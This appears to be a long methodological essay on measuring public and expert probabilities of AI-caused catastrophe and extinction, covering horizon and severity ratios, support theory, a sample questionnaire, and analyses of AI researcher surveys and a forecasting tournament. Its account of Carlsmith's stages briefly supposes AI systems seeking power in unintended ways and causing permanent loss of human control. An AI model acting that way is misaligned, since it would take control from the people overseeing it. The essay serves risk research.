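In group A, four out of five people gave flat answers and the median individual ratio is 1, but the ratio of the group's medians is 0.1, which is what a constant hazard rate would imply. In group B, four out of five people gave clearly different answers, yet the ratio of the medians is 1. This mismatch arises because each median is the middle answer to one question, regardless of how each person's answers pair up.

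People who answer 0% for both periods have no ratio, and the researcher should report their number separately.

The **share of identical answers** is the percentage of people who gave the same number for both horizons or both severities. The researcher should compare it with the share for bananas and with how reliably people repeat their own answers. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, propose two standards for judgments that can't be checked against the truth: consistency, meaning similar answers to comparable questions, and discrimination, meaning different answers to dissimilar ones. To measure consistency, the researcher can repeat one AI question at the end. If 30% of people give a different number the second time, some of the differences between people's ten-year and century answers must also be noise, and the share of identical answers will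 understate how many people meant to give the same number.

One measure is the share of impossible answers, which give extinction a higher probability than catastrophe, or ten years a higher one than a century. Carelessness will produce a few on any topic. If they are much more common for AI than for bananas, and occur mostly where the respondent dreads extinction more than catastrophe, this would support the idea that feeling influences her estimates.

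**Slope on a log-odds scale.** The earlier formula for the effect of feeling on probabilities had one number for the level, δ, and one for the slope, γ. It becomes a straight line if we take the natural logarithm of the odds, which gives the log-odds:

log-odds(stated) = ln δ + γ × log-odds(implied)

The implied probability follows from the respondent's own beliefs about arrival and danger. Suppose these imply 4.5% for ten years and 14% for a century, with log-odds of −3.06 and −1.82. If she answers 10% to both questions, her γ is 0. If she answers 8% and 12%, her log-odds rise by 0.45 where her beliefs imply a rise of 1.24, so her γ is 0.36. If her answers matched the implied probabilities, her γ would be 1.

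Errors in people's reports of their beliefs pull the estimated γ towards 0, even among people who reason well, so the researcher should not judge everyone against a γ of 1. It is safer to compare γ between more and less worried people, or between readers of the frightening account and readers of the calm one. The asteroid questions don't have this problem, because the researcher knows the right ratio without anyone having to report a timeline.

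**Interaction with worry.** The same equation can include dread, measured a week earlier on the scale from 0 to 10:

log-odds(stated) = a + γ × log-odds(implied) + c × dread + m × dread × log-odds(implied)

The coefficient c measures whether people who feel more dread give higher answers, and m measures whether their answers respond less to what they believe. If γ is 0.8 and m is −0.06, the slope is 0.8 for someone who feels no dread and 0.2 for someone at the top of the scale. Critics who attribute flat answers to fear should expect a negative m. The equation uses each person's implied probability, so it also accounts for the possibility that worried people expect powerful AI earlier. To check whether some other trait explains the result, the researcher can run the same equation on respondents' answers about asteroids, still using their dread of AI, which should make little difference to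 those answers.

### Working out how many people to survey

Estimates of AI risk vary so much that small differences between groups are hard to detect. Suppose the answers have a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, which is roughly what results when 70% of people say 3% and 30% say 50%. The researcher wants to detect a 2-point difference between two groups, such as 10% against 12%, with 80% power. That means an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result, at the usual 5% level, if the difference is real. The number of people in each group is:

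n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 22² ÷ 2² ≈ 1,900

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Comparing two horizons therefore takes 3,800 people, and a separate group for each of the four questions takes 7,600. The required number falls quickly as the difference between the true averages grows. If the constant hazard rate were right and the true averages were 1% and 10%, fewer than 100 people per group would be enough. A fairly small sample can therefore rule out a constant hazard rate, but establishing that answers are truly flat, and not just flatter than they should be, takes a much larger one.

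A sample that is too small can make people look insensitive when they aren't. If groups of 200 people give average estimates of 10% and 12%, the difference won't be statistically significant, but the data will be compatible with a gap of more than 6 points. A researcher who wants to claim that answers don't change with severity or time horizon should report the range of gaps compatible with the data and show that it excludes the difference the respondents' beliefs imply.

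Asking the same people both questions requires a much smaller sample, because each person serves as their own comparison. If the correlation between people's two answers is 0.8, the change between them has a standard deviation of about 14 points, and 380 people are enough to detect an average change of 2 points. Testing whether fear makes the change 2 points smaller requires about 760 people to read the frightening account and another 760 to read the calm one, or 1,520 in total. If each person answered only one question, the same test would require about 15,000 people.

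These calculations use averages in percentage points to keep the arithmetic simple. The ratios and log-odds slopes need their own calculations, based on how much they vary in a pilot survey.

### A complete questionnaire

The following questionnaire is meant for about 3,000 members of the public. Any of four AI questions may come first, so each will have about 750 first answers, enough to detect a difference of about 3 points between any two. Each account will have 1,500 readers, about twice as many as the fear comparison needs.

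**One week earlier, in a survey about science and technology**

1. How much dread do you feel when you think about each of these topics? (0 = none, 10 = as much as you have ever felt. The ten topics include AI, asteroids and plant diseases.)
2. How likely is it that somebody will build an AI capable of killing everyone before the end of 2036? Before the end of 2126?
3. If somebody builds such an AI before the end of 2036, how likely is it that humanity will die out as a result? What if they first build it after 2036?
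4. If AI killed at least one in ten people, how likely is it that humanity would die out?

**The main survey**

5. Please read this account. (The computer randomly selects the frightening or the calm version.)

For questions 6 to 16, type a percentage from 0 to 100. You can use decimals. Type 0 only if you think the event is impossible. (Questions 6 to 9 appear one at a time, in random order. Question 10 always follows them.)

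6. How likely is it that AI will kill at least one in ten people, more than 800 million, in the next ten years, before the end of 2036? Count every case in which humanity dies out, quickly or slowly.
7. How likely is it that AI will kill at least one in ten people, more than 800 million, in the next hundred years, before the end of 2126? Count every case in which humanity dies out, quickly or slowly.
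8. How likely is it that AI will cause humanity to die out in the next ten years, before the end of 2036?
9. How likely is it that AI will cause humanity to die out in the next hundred years, before the end of 2126?
10. How likely is it that AI will cause humanity to die out in the next twelve months?
11. How likely is it that plant diseases will destroy at least one in ten of the world's banana plantations before the end of 2036? Before the end of 2126? Count cases in which they destroy all of them.
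12. How likely is it that plant diseases will destroy all of the world's banana plantations before the end of 2036? Before the end of 2126?
13. How likely is it that an asteroid impact will cause humanity to die out before the end of 2036? Before the end of 2126?
14. (The computer repeats whichever of questions 6 to 9 the respondent answered first.)
15. How likely is it that somebody will build an AI capable of killing everyone before the end of 2036? Before the end of 2126?
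16. Suppose every country agreed to a ban, and nobody could build such an AI before 2050. How likely is it that AI would cause humanity to die out before the end of 2036?
17. How much dread do you feel right now when you imagine AI killing one in ten people? When you imagine it killing everyone? (0 to 10)
18. Here are your answers to questions 6 to 10. Would you like to change any of them? If some are the same, please explain why.

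The AI questions come directly after the account, so that respondents answer them before its effect wears off and before they have practiced on the other topics. The banana and asteroid questions follow in random order, again one at a time. At the end, the researcher tells everyone that the account was fiction.

The table shows the pattern that each explanation predicts. The ratios are horizon ratios.

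| Explanation | AI | Bananas and asteroids | Ban until 2050 | Frightening account, compared with calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She forecasts from the arrival of powerful AI | Ratio matches her timeline, and the twelve-month answer is much lower | Well below 1 | Close to zero | Same ratio, unless her timeline changed |
| Feeling replaces the forecast | Near 1, especially if she dreads AI | Well below 1 for bananas, higher for asteroids if she dreads them | Little change | Ratio moves towards 1 |
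| Fear only raises the level | Close to what her timeline implies | Well below 1 | Close to zero | All answers rise, ratio barely moves |
| She weighs the arguments and ignores the period | Near 1 | Near 1 | Lower, because a ban is a strong argument | Little change |
| She repeats numbers out of habit | Near 1 | Near 1 | Little change | Little change |
| She uses a number to say "this is serious" | Near 1 | Well below 1 | Little change | Little change |

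The severity ratio should follow the same patterns, with her answer to question 4 in place of the timeline. However, it may rise above 1 if she relies on feeling and dreads extinction more than catastrophe.

The hardest groups to tell apart will be respondents who use a number to say "this is serious" and those who rely on feeling. Contingent valuation researchers call a similar problem symbolic bias, in which people respond to what a thing stands for and not to its size. Both groups give flat answers about AI and sensible ones about bananas, and both may feel a great deal of dread. Only the frightening account can separate them, and only if it frightens people. Someone who already rates her dread of AI at 10 cannot give a higher rating, so the comparison will be most informative among people whose ratings were moderate at the start of the week.

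## Breaking a disaster into parts and adding up the probabilities

The researcher varies the severity or the time horizon in the questionnaire and checks whether the answers change. A companion test keeps the event the same and changes only its description. The researcher asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction this century, then asks about each way it could happen, such as an engineered virus, a nuclear war or a takeover by machines, and adds up those answers. If the list covers every possibility without overlap, the sum should equal the first answer.

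People's probabilities for the parts of a disaster often add up to more than their probability for the whole, which psychologists call subadditivity. This mismatch is clearer evidence of error than giving the same answer for different time horizons, because no belief about AI can justify it. A respondent who says 10% for ten years and 10% for a century may expect powerful AI within the decade. But if she says 10% for extinction and her answers for non-overlapping extinction scenarios add up to 18%, at least one of her answers is wrong.

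### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If either A or B must be true, but not both, her probability for A is:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

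Unpacking an event means naming the separate ways it could come about. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) uses homicide as an example. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" describe the same event, but the longer description usually has more support. It may remind people of cases they would have overlooked, or draw more attention to cases they already had in mind. Unpacking the event being judged therefore tends to raise its judged probability, while unpacking the alternative tends to lower it.

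The original theory treated the support for an unpacked description as the sum of the support for its parts. In 1997, Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky revised the theory to make that sum an upper limit, so people who judge each part separately may reach a higher total than people who see all the parts listed in one question.

As an invented example, suppose a respondent's support for "AI causes human extinction this century" is 10 and her support for "it does not" is 90, so she answers 10%. If the question instead listed a takeover by AI (support of 8), an engineered virus (5), a nuclear war that AI sets off (3) and any other way (4), her support for extinction could rise to 20. If it listed ways humanity could escape, her support for survival could rise to 135: nobody builds such an AI (50), safety measures work (45), or the AI has no reason to kill everyone (40).

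| What the question lists | Support for extinction | Support for survival | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Ways to die out | 20 | 90 | 18% |
| Ways to survive | 10 | 135 | 7% |
| Both | 20 | 135 | 13% |

She learns no new facts about AI from any of these versions, yet her answer ranges from 7% to 18%. The theory doesn't show which answer is most accurate. A long list of ways to die out may remind her of possibilities she overlooked, or may make remote ones seem more likely than they are.

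### Majors, cars and plane crashes

Koehler and colleagues tested subadditivity on 115 students and staff at Stanford. Participants read about university students who were each majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and were told one course each student had taken. They then judged how likely it was that a given student had a given major. For each course, the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. The researchers scattered the questions and changed the names of the described students so that participants would not feel obliged to make their answers add up. Only 7 of the 115 gave totals of 100% or less.

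The totals were higher for a course typical of social science students, such as statistics, than for an atypical one, such as French literature. Koehler and colleagues call this the enhancement effect. Taking statistics is some evidence for each of the four majors, so people raised all four probabilities, although a rise in one should mean a fall in another.

Experts have this problem too. Koehler and colleagues cite studies in which physicians and options traders gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

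In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people give too little weight to what a list leaves out. They showed people fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that will not start. When the researchers removed several branches, people should have moved all of the missing probability to the branch for other problems, but they moved only a small part of it. Respondents could likewise give too little probability to "any other way" in a survey that first names three AI scenarios.

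Naming a part can make it seem worth more than the whole. In hypothetical choices about flight insurance, people would pay more for cover against a terrorist attack than for cover against a crash from any cause, which includes terrorism. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) conclude in *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions* that such choices violate basic laws of probability. The affect heuristic may explain the result, since terrorism is frightening, but the word "terrorism" also reminds people of a cause that "any cause" does not bring to mind. Participants also answered with prices, which can differ from how likely they think an event is.

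American insurers once made a similar mistake, according to *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2012). From the 1930s, property insurance moved from covering a list of named causes to covering every cause the policy did not exclude. Most commercial policies therefore covered terrorism at almost no extra charge, even after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing killed six people and caused $725 million of insured damage. After the September 2001 attacks, many insurers excluded terrorism from their general policies, and those that sold separate cover charged very high prices.

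Kunreuther and Pauly suggest that insurers had ignored causes whose probability seemed too low to worry about. But the change in price doesn't isolate the effect of naming terrorism, because insurers had also just paid most of $40 billion in claims and had good reason to reassess the risk.

They also describe how an insurer could reasonably price a policy that covers everything. It would estimate the probability of loss from the causes it can name, then add a probability for all other causes, based on past losses from causes nobody had listed. Forecasters of human extinction can also name causes, but they have no past human extinctions from which to estimate the probability of the causes they can't name.

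### When naming the parts lowers the total

Unpacking doesn't always raise an estimate. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that naming a few unlikely examples of a category can lower its judged probability. The examples draw attention away from more likely possibilities. A question about "extinction caused by AI, for example through nanobots or a new ice age" might therefore produce a lower answer than the same question without the examples.

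The probabilities attached to the parts also matter. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told 390 people that everyone has a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. One group read that a single kind of flea spreads it. Another read that seven kinds do, and a third read about the same seven kinds with a probability for each, such as 8%, adding up to 58%. All three groups then rated how likely people were to catch the infection, on a scale from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely".

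People who saw the separate probabilities gave lower ratings, although everyone had read the same total. Karmarkar and Kupor think people who see several small numbers form an overall impression that is closer to their average than to their sum. In some of their other experiments, adding an unlikely cause lowered the ratings even though it raised the actual probability.

These participants rated a probability that the researchers had given them, whereas someone answering a question about AI has to produce their own. Even so, the finding suggests that researchers should ask for the overall probability first, or ask separate groups about the overall probability and the individual scenarios. Otherwise, a respondent who has just typed 3%, 2%, 1% and 1% for four scenarios may give a lower overall figure because those numbers are small.

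### Splitting a long period into shorter ones

A researcher can unpack time in the same way, by asking about each part of a century separately. Support theory suggests that people will give a higher total this way, because "between 2060 and 2080" makes them think about years that "this century" leaves vague. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration may have shown this effect, since their median estimates for three periods added up to more than their estimate for the whole thousand years. This is weak evidence, because the medians for separate periods often don't add up to the median for the whole for other reasons.

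Whether the answers should add up depends on the wording of the question. A post on the political science site Good Authority considers a 50% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. At a constant hazard rate that is 6.7% a year, and ten of these annual risks add up to 67%. The sum can exceed 50% without any error because each annual figure assumes that no attack has happened yet. For the parts to add up to the whole, the researcher must ask for the probability, as seen from today, that the first attack comes in a particular year.

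Asking about the remaining ninety years is a useful check on a respondent who gives extinction a 10% chance within ten years and 10% within a hundred. Suppose she gives 5% to extinction between the start of 2037 and the end of 2126. Her ten-year and later answers then add up to 15%, which contradicts her 10% for the century, so she can't have meant that all the risk falls in the first decade.

The same check works for severity. A respondent who gives 10% to both catastrophe and extinction should give 0% to "AI kills at least one in ten people, but humanity survives".

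Some people will give a few per cent to any possibility a question names, even if they had good reasons for their flat answers. The asteroid questions can show how common this is. With a constant hazard rate, the risk for the later ninety years should be about nine times the risk for the first ten, and the two should add up to the risk for the century. If the sums of people's asteroid answers are off by about as much as the sums of their AI answers, the researcher has learned little about AI in particular.

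### Scenarios push estimates up and stages push them down

People who argue about AI risk often break it into parts. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute summarised the arguments teams made in the 2022 tournament. Forecasters who thought the risk was higher pointed to many ways AI could cause a disaster, including nanobots, pathogens, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies nobody has thought of. Those who thought it was lower pointed to obstacles, such as remote populations, human resistance and the chance that AI improves security.

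A list of ways humanity could die out and a list of obstacles to extinction are both legitimate arguments, but support theory predicts that either would change a reader's estimate partly because it presents the possibilities as separate items. Someone who reads ten ways and then ten obstacles might raise her estimate far above her original answer, then return to near it.

A researcher could test this by asking one group for the probability of extinction from AI this century and another group for the probability of each of five scenarios, the last being "any other way". The scenarios must not overlap, because an AI that starts a nuclear war to seize power would otherwise count under both nuclear war and takeover. Asking for the main cause of extinction mostly solves this. Respondents could also estimate frequencies, such as how many of 1,000 possible futures end in extinction, since *Support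 Theory* reports that subadditivity is weaker for frequencies than for probabilities.

Multiplying stages is the other common way to break down an estimate. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each of his stages assumes that the earlier ones have happened. The first four were:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically (65%).
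- There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
- It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some of the deployed systems seek power in ways that cause great damage, for example more than $1 trillion (65%).

Multiplying these gives 13.5%. The remaining steps are that the great damage leads to a permanent loss of human control, and that this loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave these steps a combined probability of a little under 40%, which brought his final estimate to about 5%. He raised that estimate to more than 10% the following year.

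Hadshar's table lists the first figure, rounded to 14%, alongside forecasts of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The two are not comparable, because $1 trillion in damage need not kill anyone.

Critics think estimates like Carlsmith's are too low, and some call the error the multiple-stage fallacy. One cause is that forecasters are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. If six stages each have a true probability of 98%, the product is 89%. A cautious forecaster who says 90% for each gets 53%.

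Forecasters can also underestimate the risk by forgetting that each stage's probability should assume the earlier stages have happened. Suppose two stages each have a 50% chance, but the second has an 80% chance if the first happens. The probability of both is 40%, but a forecaster who multiplies 50% by 50% gets 25%. Multiplying the stages also leaves out cases where the disaster happens without one of them. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

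Support theory gives the critics another argument, though their case doesn't depend on it. Disaster happens only if every stage does, so each stage is also a way to avoid it. Listing six stages therefore unpacks survival into six ways it could happen, which lowers the estimated probability of disaster.

Carlsmith replied to critics of his draft that leaving an argument in one piece can hide how many things must be true at once. Forecasters of geopolitical events often break questions into stages for this reason, since people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. He also doubted that the routes his stages miss make up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, his 5% estimate would double to 10%, which is still far from certain. He was unsure of his numbers and gave a range from 0.1% to 40%.

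His product is also sensitive to small changes. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first four stages raises their product from 13.5% to 25%. A forecaster who finds her result too low can therefore nearly double it without changing any answer very much, and she can lower a result that seems too high in the same way.

Breaking a disaster into stages can also show that an overall estimate is too low. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave AI a median 0.225% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, they gave 1%. These estimates are consistent only if the chance of AGI by 2070 is at most 22.5%, since a higher chance would imply an overall risk above 0.225%. The domain experts gave 2% and 6%, which allows at most a one-in-three chance. A forecaster who accepts both of her group's estimates but thinks AGI by 2070 is more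 likely than they allow should raise her overall estimate. This check is rough because the figures are medians and the later question did not define extinction.

The test for flat answers also relies on stages, but the arrival model used to calculate a respondent's implied probability has only two, so errors can't compound much. A researcher who split the second stage into five would probably get lower implied probabilities, and might wrongly conclude that fear had inflated the respondent's direct answer.

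### Why the tournament's totals exceed the sums

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters estimated the total risk of catastrophe and of extinction, and the risk from individual causes. They gave the totals as separate answers instead of adding up the causes. The table shows the superforecasters' medians for 2100, as Hadshar reports them.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
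| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Pathogens, natural and engineered | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Natural disasters such as asteroid impacts | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the causes | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |

The sums are smaller than the totals, at 88% of the total for catastrophe and only 47% for extinction, whereas subadditivity would make them larger. Overlap between causes can't explain the shortfall, because counting the same disaster twice would raise the sum.

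Some of the gap probably comes from causes that forecasters were not asked about separately. To explain the whole gap for extinction, these causes would have to account for 0.53 percentage points, more than AI does. Forecasters may also have rounded a small total up to 1%. The pathogen estimates come from a survey that most participants answered after the tournament, so the group was slightly different.

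The median estimates for each cause also may not add up to the median total, even if every forecaster's own numbers add up. Suppose three forecasters each put the total risk of extinction at 1%. One gives 0.8% to AI and 0.1% each to nuclear war and pathogens. Another gives 0.8% to nuclear war and 0.1% each to the other two causes, and the third gives 0.8% to pathogens and 0.1% each to the other two. The median for every cause is 0.1%, so the medians add up to 0.3%, while the median total is 1%.

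Forecasters who disagree about the most dangerous cause can therefore produce a large gap between them without making a mistake. They probably disagree more about extinction, where a few people give a cause a hundred times the probability others do. That would help explain why the gap is wider for extinction.

Averages, unlike medians, add up. In the example, the average for each cause is a third of a per cent, and the three sum to 1%. But a single forecaster who says 50% can dominate the average of a group whose other answers are below 1%. It is best to add up each person's answers, compare the sum with that person's total, and only then take the median of the results. The published medians can't show whether individual superforecasters were subadditive.

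### Attention, memory and dread

Dread could produce subadditivity. The support for a description may reflect an analysis of data, as Koehler and colleagues note, or only an impression. If a respondent judges by her fear of AI, each scenario might frighten her about as much as extinction in general. She would then give each of four scenarios about 10%, the same as extinction in general, for a total of about 40%.

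But the Stanford participants had no reason to dread a student's major, and nearly all of them still gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Attention and memory are enough to explain that. If a respondent gives 10% for the whole disaster but her scenarios add up to 18%, her answers show that her estimate depends on how the question describes the event. They don't show that fear produced it. A critic can reasonably call the 10% unstable, but it may still come from someone who thought about the evidence and forgot part of it.

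Comparing worried people with unworried ones doesn't show whether worry affects subadditivity, because of the enhancement effect. Someone who follows AI closely is likely to be more worried, and may also know of evidence that makes every scenario more plausible, just as a statistics course was evidence for all four majors. That evidence would make her probabilities add up to a higher total than other people's even if she felt no fear. A correlation between worry and subadditivity would therefore appear even if worry had no effect.

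Bananas can serve as a control here as well. The researcher can ask for the probability that plant disease destroys all the world's banana plantations, then ask separately about fungi, bacteria, viruses and any other disease. If the probabilities of the AI scenarios add up to 1.8 times the probability given for the AI disaster as a whole, and the same ratio for plant diseases is 1.7, dread explains little of the excess. A ratio of 4 for AI would suggest that dread matters, especially if the ratio were higher among people who had just read the frightening account.

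The choice of scenarios can help to isolate the effect of memory. One group lists every way in which AI might kill everyone. The researcher then picks some scenarios that most people listed and some that hardly anyone did, making sure the two kinds are equally frightening. A new group is asked for an estimate, with either the common or the rare scenarios named in the question. If memory is responsible, the rare scenarios should raise the estimate more, because people had already counted the common ones. If both kinds raise it equally, the cause is more likely to be attention or feeling, which are hard to separate because a frightening scenario also holds people's attention.

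## Reading the AI surveys that varied severity or horizon

No survey of AI risk has included every part of the questionnaire set out earlier, but several have varied the severity of the outcome or the time horizon. Although their organisers mostly wanted to know how large the risk is, the published figures let us calculate horizon or severity ratios for some groups.

### Four questions to AI researchers

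AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The third survey, in autumn 2023, is the most useful here because the organisers randomly varied the question wording. They invited people who had published in the past year at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part, 15% of those contacted.

As Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, explain, nearly all participants answered a question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They assumed that it would exist one day and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each participant also saw one of three questions about extinction:

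- **General wording.** How likely are future AI advances to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity?
- **Century wording.** How likely is this within the next 100 years?
- **Control wording.** How likely is human inability to control future advanced AI systems to cause the same outcome?

The table combines their figures with the share of people who gave at least 10%, taken from the version Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

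| Question | People | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General wording | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 | 5% | 47% |
| Century wording | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 5% | 41% |
| Control wording | 661 | 19.4% | 26 | 10% | 51% |
| Extremely bad outcome | 2,704 | 9% | – | 5% | 38% |

The general wording covers every case that the century and control wordings cover, so neither of the narrower questions should have received a higher estimate than the general one.

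### Does the century make a difference?

The average for the century wording is 1.8 points lower than for the general wording. To see whether chance could produce that gap, we need the standard error of each average, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. It is 23 ÷ √1,321, or 0.63 points, for the general wording and 22.2 ÷ √655, or 0.87 points, for the century wording. The standard error of the difference is:

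√(0.63² + 0.87²) ≈ 1.1 points

The data are compatible with a true difference of about −0.3 to 3.9 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.8 points would require about 2,500 people for each wording.

The median is 5% under both the general and century wordings, but 47% of people gave at least 10% under the general wording and only 41% did under the century wording. That gap of 6 points has a standard error of 2.4, so chance would rarely produce it. The medians don't show this shift because people favour round numbers, so a group's median stays near 5% until half the group gives 10% or more, then jumps to 10%. The control wording has twice the median of the general wording only because 51% of people gave at least 10% instead of 47%.

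So the time limit probably lowered the answers a little. The horizon ratio, here the century average divided by the average with no time limit, is 0.89, and the data are compatible with anything from about 0.77 to 1.02. Whether the limit lowered the answers enough depends on when the researchers expected the danger to come. In *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called the idea that much of the risk lies more than 100 years away far-fetched. Someone who agrees should give nearly the same answer to both questions.

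The researchers' timelines only partly support the commenter. They gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047, so if the risk depends on it, most of the risk should fall within the century. But they gave the full automation of labour, meaning machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, a 50% chance only by 2116. If the risk depended on that, and everyone expected it to happen eventually, little more than half the risk would fall within 100 years. The average answer to the century wording would then have been between 8% and 9%, well below 14.4%.

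This makes the comparison a weak test of flatness, because people who expect powerful AI within a few decades should give the same answer to both questions, and so would people who ignore the time limit. A ten-year version of the question would have distinguished the two groups.

### A narrower event with a higher average

The control wording is a better test because beliefs about timing cannot explain the result. A disaster caused by human inability to control AI is one kind of disaster caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more likely. Yet its average estimate was 3.2 points higher than the average for the general wording, with a standard error of 1.2, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In the 2022 survey the gap was 4.8 points, from much smaller groups of 162 and 149 people. Weighting the two surveys by their precision gives a gap of about 3.5 points with a standard error of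 1.1.

As groups, the researchers gave incoherent answers in two consecutive surveys. This is the same kind of error as paying more for flight insurance against terrorism than against a crash from any cause. Naming the loss of control may have brought to mind a danger that "future AI advances" did not, and it may also have frightened people more.

Misreading could also produce this result. Someone in a hurry may overlook the second half of the question, about extinction, and give the probability that humans will be unable to control advanced AI. If just 8% of the group answered 50% instead of 10%, the average would rise by 3.2 points. Since each person saw only one wording, we can't tell whether many people gave slightly higher answers or a few gave much higher ones.

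### The outcome that should have scored higher

The result for the question about extremely bad outcomes was surprising in the opposite direction. The question gives extinction as an example, includes other terrible outcomes, and is conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing. All of this should raise the estimate, but the average was 9%, a little over half of the 16.2% for the general wording.

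Some of the gap may reflect real beliefs. A researcher might expect humanity to lose power permanently but think this merely bad, or even good. Or she might expect an AI well short of high-level machine intelligence to cause the disaster. But support theory offers a simpler explanation. Naming the alternatives to an event tends to lower its judged probability, and the question lists four outcomes better than "extremely bad".

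Grace and colleagues noticed that the medians were close, at 5% for this question and 5% or 10% for the others. They suggest that most people who thought of an extremely bad outcome had extinction or disempowerment in mind, which would mean a severity ratio near 1. The averages don't fit this reading, because their ratio is 1.8 and a severity ratio can't exceed 1.

The averages were also much closer a year earlier, at 14% for extremely bad outcomes and 15.7% for the general wording. By 2023 the average for extremely bad outcomes had fallen by five points, while the average for the general wording had risen slightly. Each participant answered one question of each kind, so researchers could use the individual responses to count how many people gave extinction or disempowerment a higher probability than an extremely bad outcome.

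### How the same researchers answered calmer questions

The survey also included questions about events that evoke much less dread. These provide a rough control for the effect of emotion, which a critic might blame for the inconsistencies.

Surveyed researchers, for example, put high-level machine intelligence and the full automation of labour 69 years apart. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap, but they point out that the question about occupations came after several about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon.

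The answer format also mattered. Some people gave the probability of high-level machine intelligence by certain years, and others gave the years by which its probability would reach certain levels. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years, and the second group's after 17. Given differences this large, a 3.2-point gap between two wordings about extinction is unsurprising. AI researchers' answers depend heavily on how a question describes an event, whether or not the event is frightening.

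About 300 researchers estimated the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within 2 years of high-level machine intelligence, and within 30 years. Their medians were 20% and 80%. For the chance that AI would become vastly better than humans at all professions, the medians for the same two periods were 10% and 60%. At a constant hazard rate, 10% over 2 years implies 79% over 30 years, so these estimates rose substantially with the time horizon, but somewhat less than a constant rate would predict.

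These researchers can therefore adjust their estimates to the time horizon. The survey can't show whether they would do so for extinction, because it didn't include questions about extinction over both a short and a long period.

### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after they removed people invited by mistake.

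The general wording now had a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%, double the median of 2023. As before, the median's move from one round number to another exaggerates the change. Across all three wordings, the share of people who gave at least 10% rose only from about 47% to 51%. The researchers still disagreed widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for a December 2024 survey that appears to be this one.

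Portfolio gives a combined average of 18.2% for the three wordings, from 1,489 people. That is close to the 18.3% for the general wording, but it doesn't show that the wording had stopped mattering. The two averages could be just as close if the control wording were several points higher and the century wording several points lower. Something close to this happened in 2023, when the combined average was 16.6% and the general one 16.2%, even though the other two wordings were 5 points apart. A test of sensitivity needs the differences between wordings, which a combined average cancels out.

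The researchers also expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, giving it a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. If they think the risk depends on it, their estimates under the century wording should have moved even closer to those under the general wording.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 competition, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, comes much closer to a full test because forecasters estimated the chance of both catastrophe and extinction from AI by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They worked first alone and then in teams, where they exchanged arguments and could revise their forecasts. According to Grace and colleagues, the organisers asked 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 general experts on existential risk.

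The table gives the medians for the AI experts and the superforecasters, along with the two ratios.

| Group and event | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | 2030 divided by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts: catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.03 |
| AI experts: extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.007 |
| AI experts: severity ratio | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.25 | |
| Superforecasters: catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.005 |
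| Superforecasters: extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.0003 |
| Superforecasters: severity ratio | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 | |

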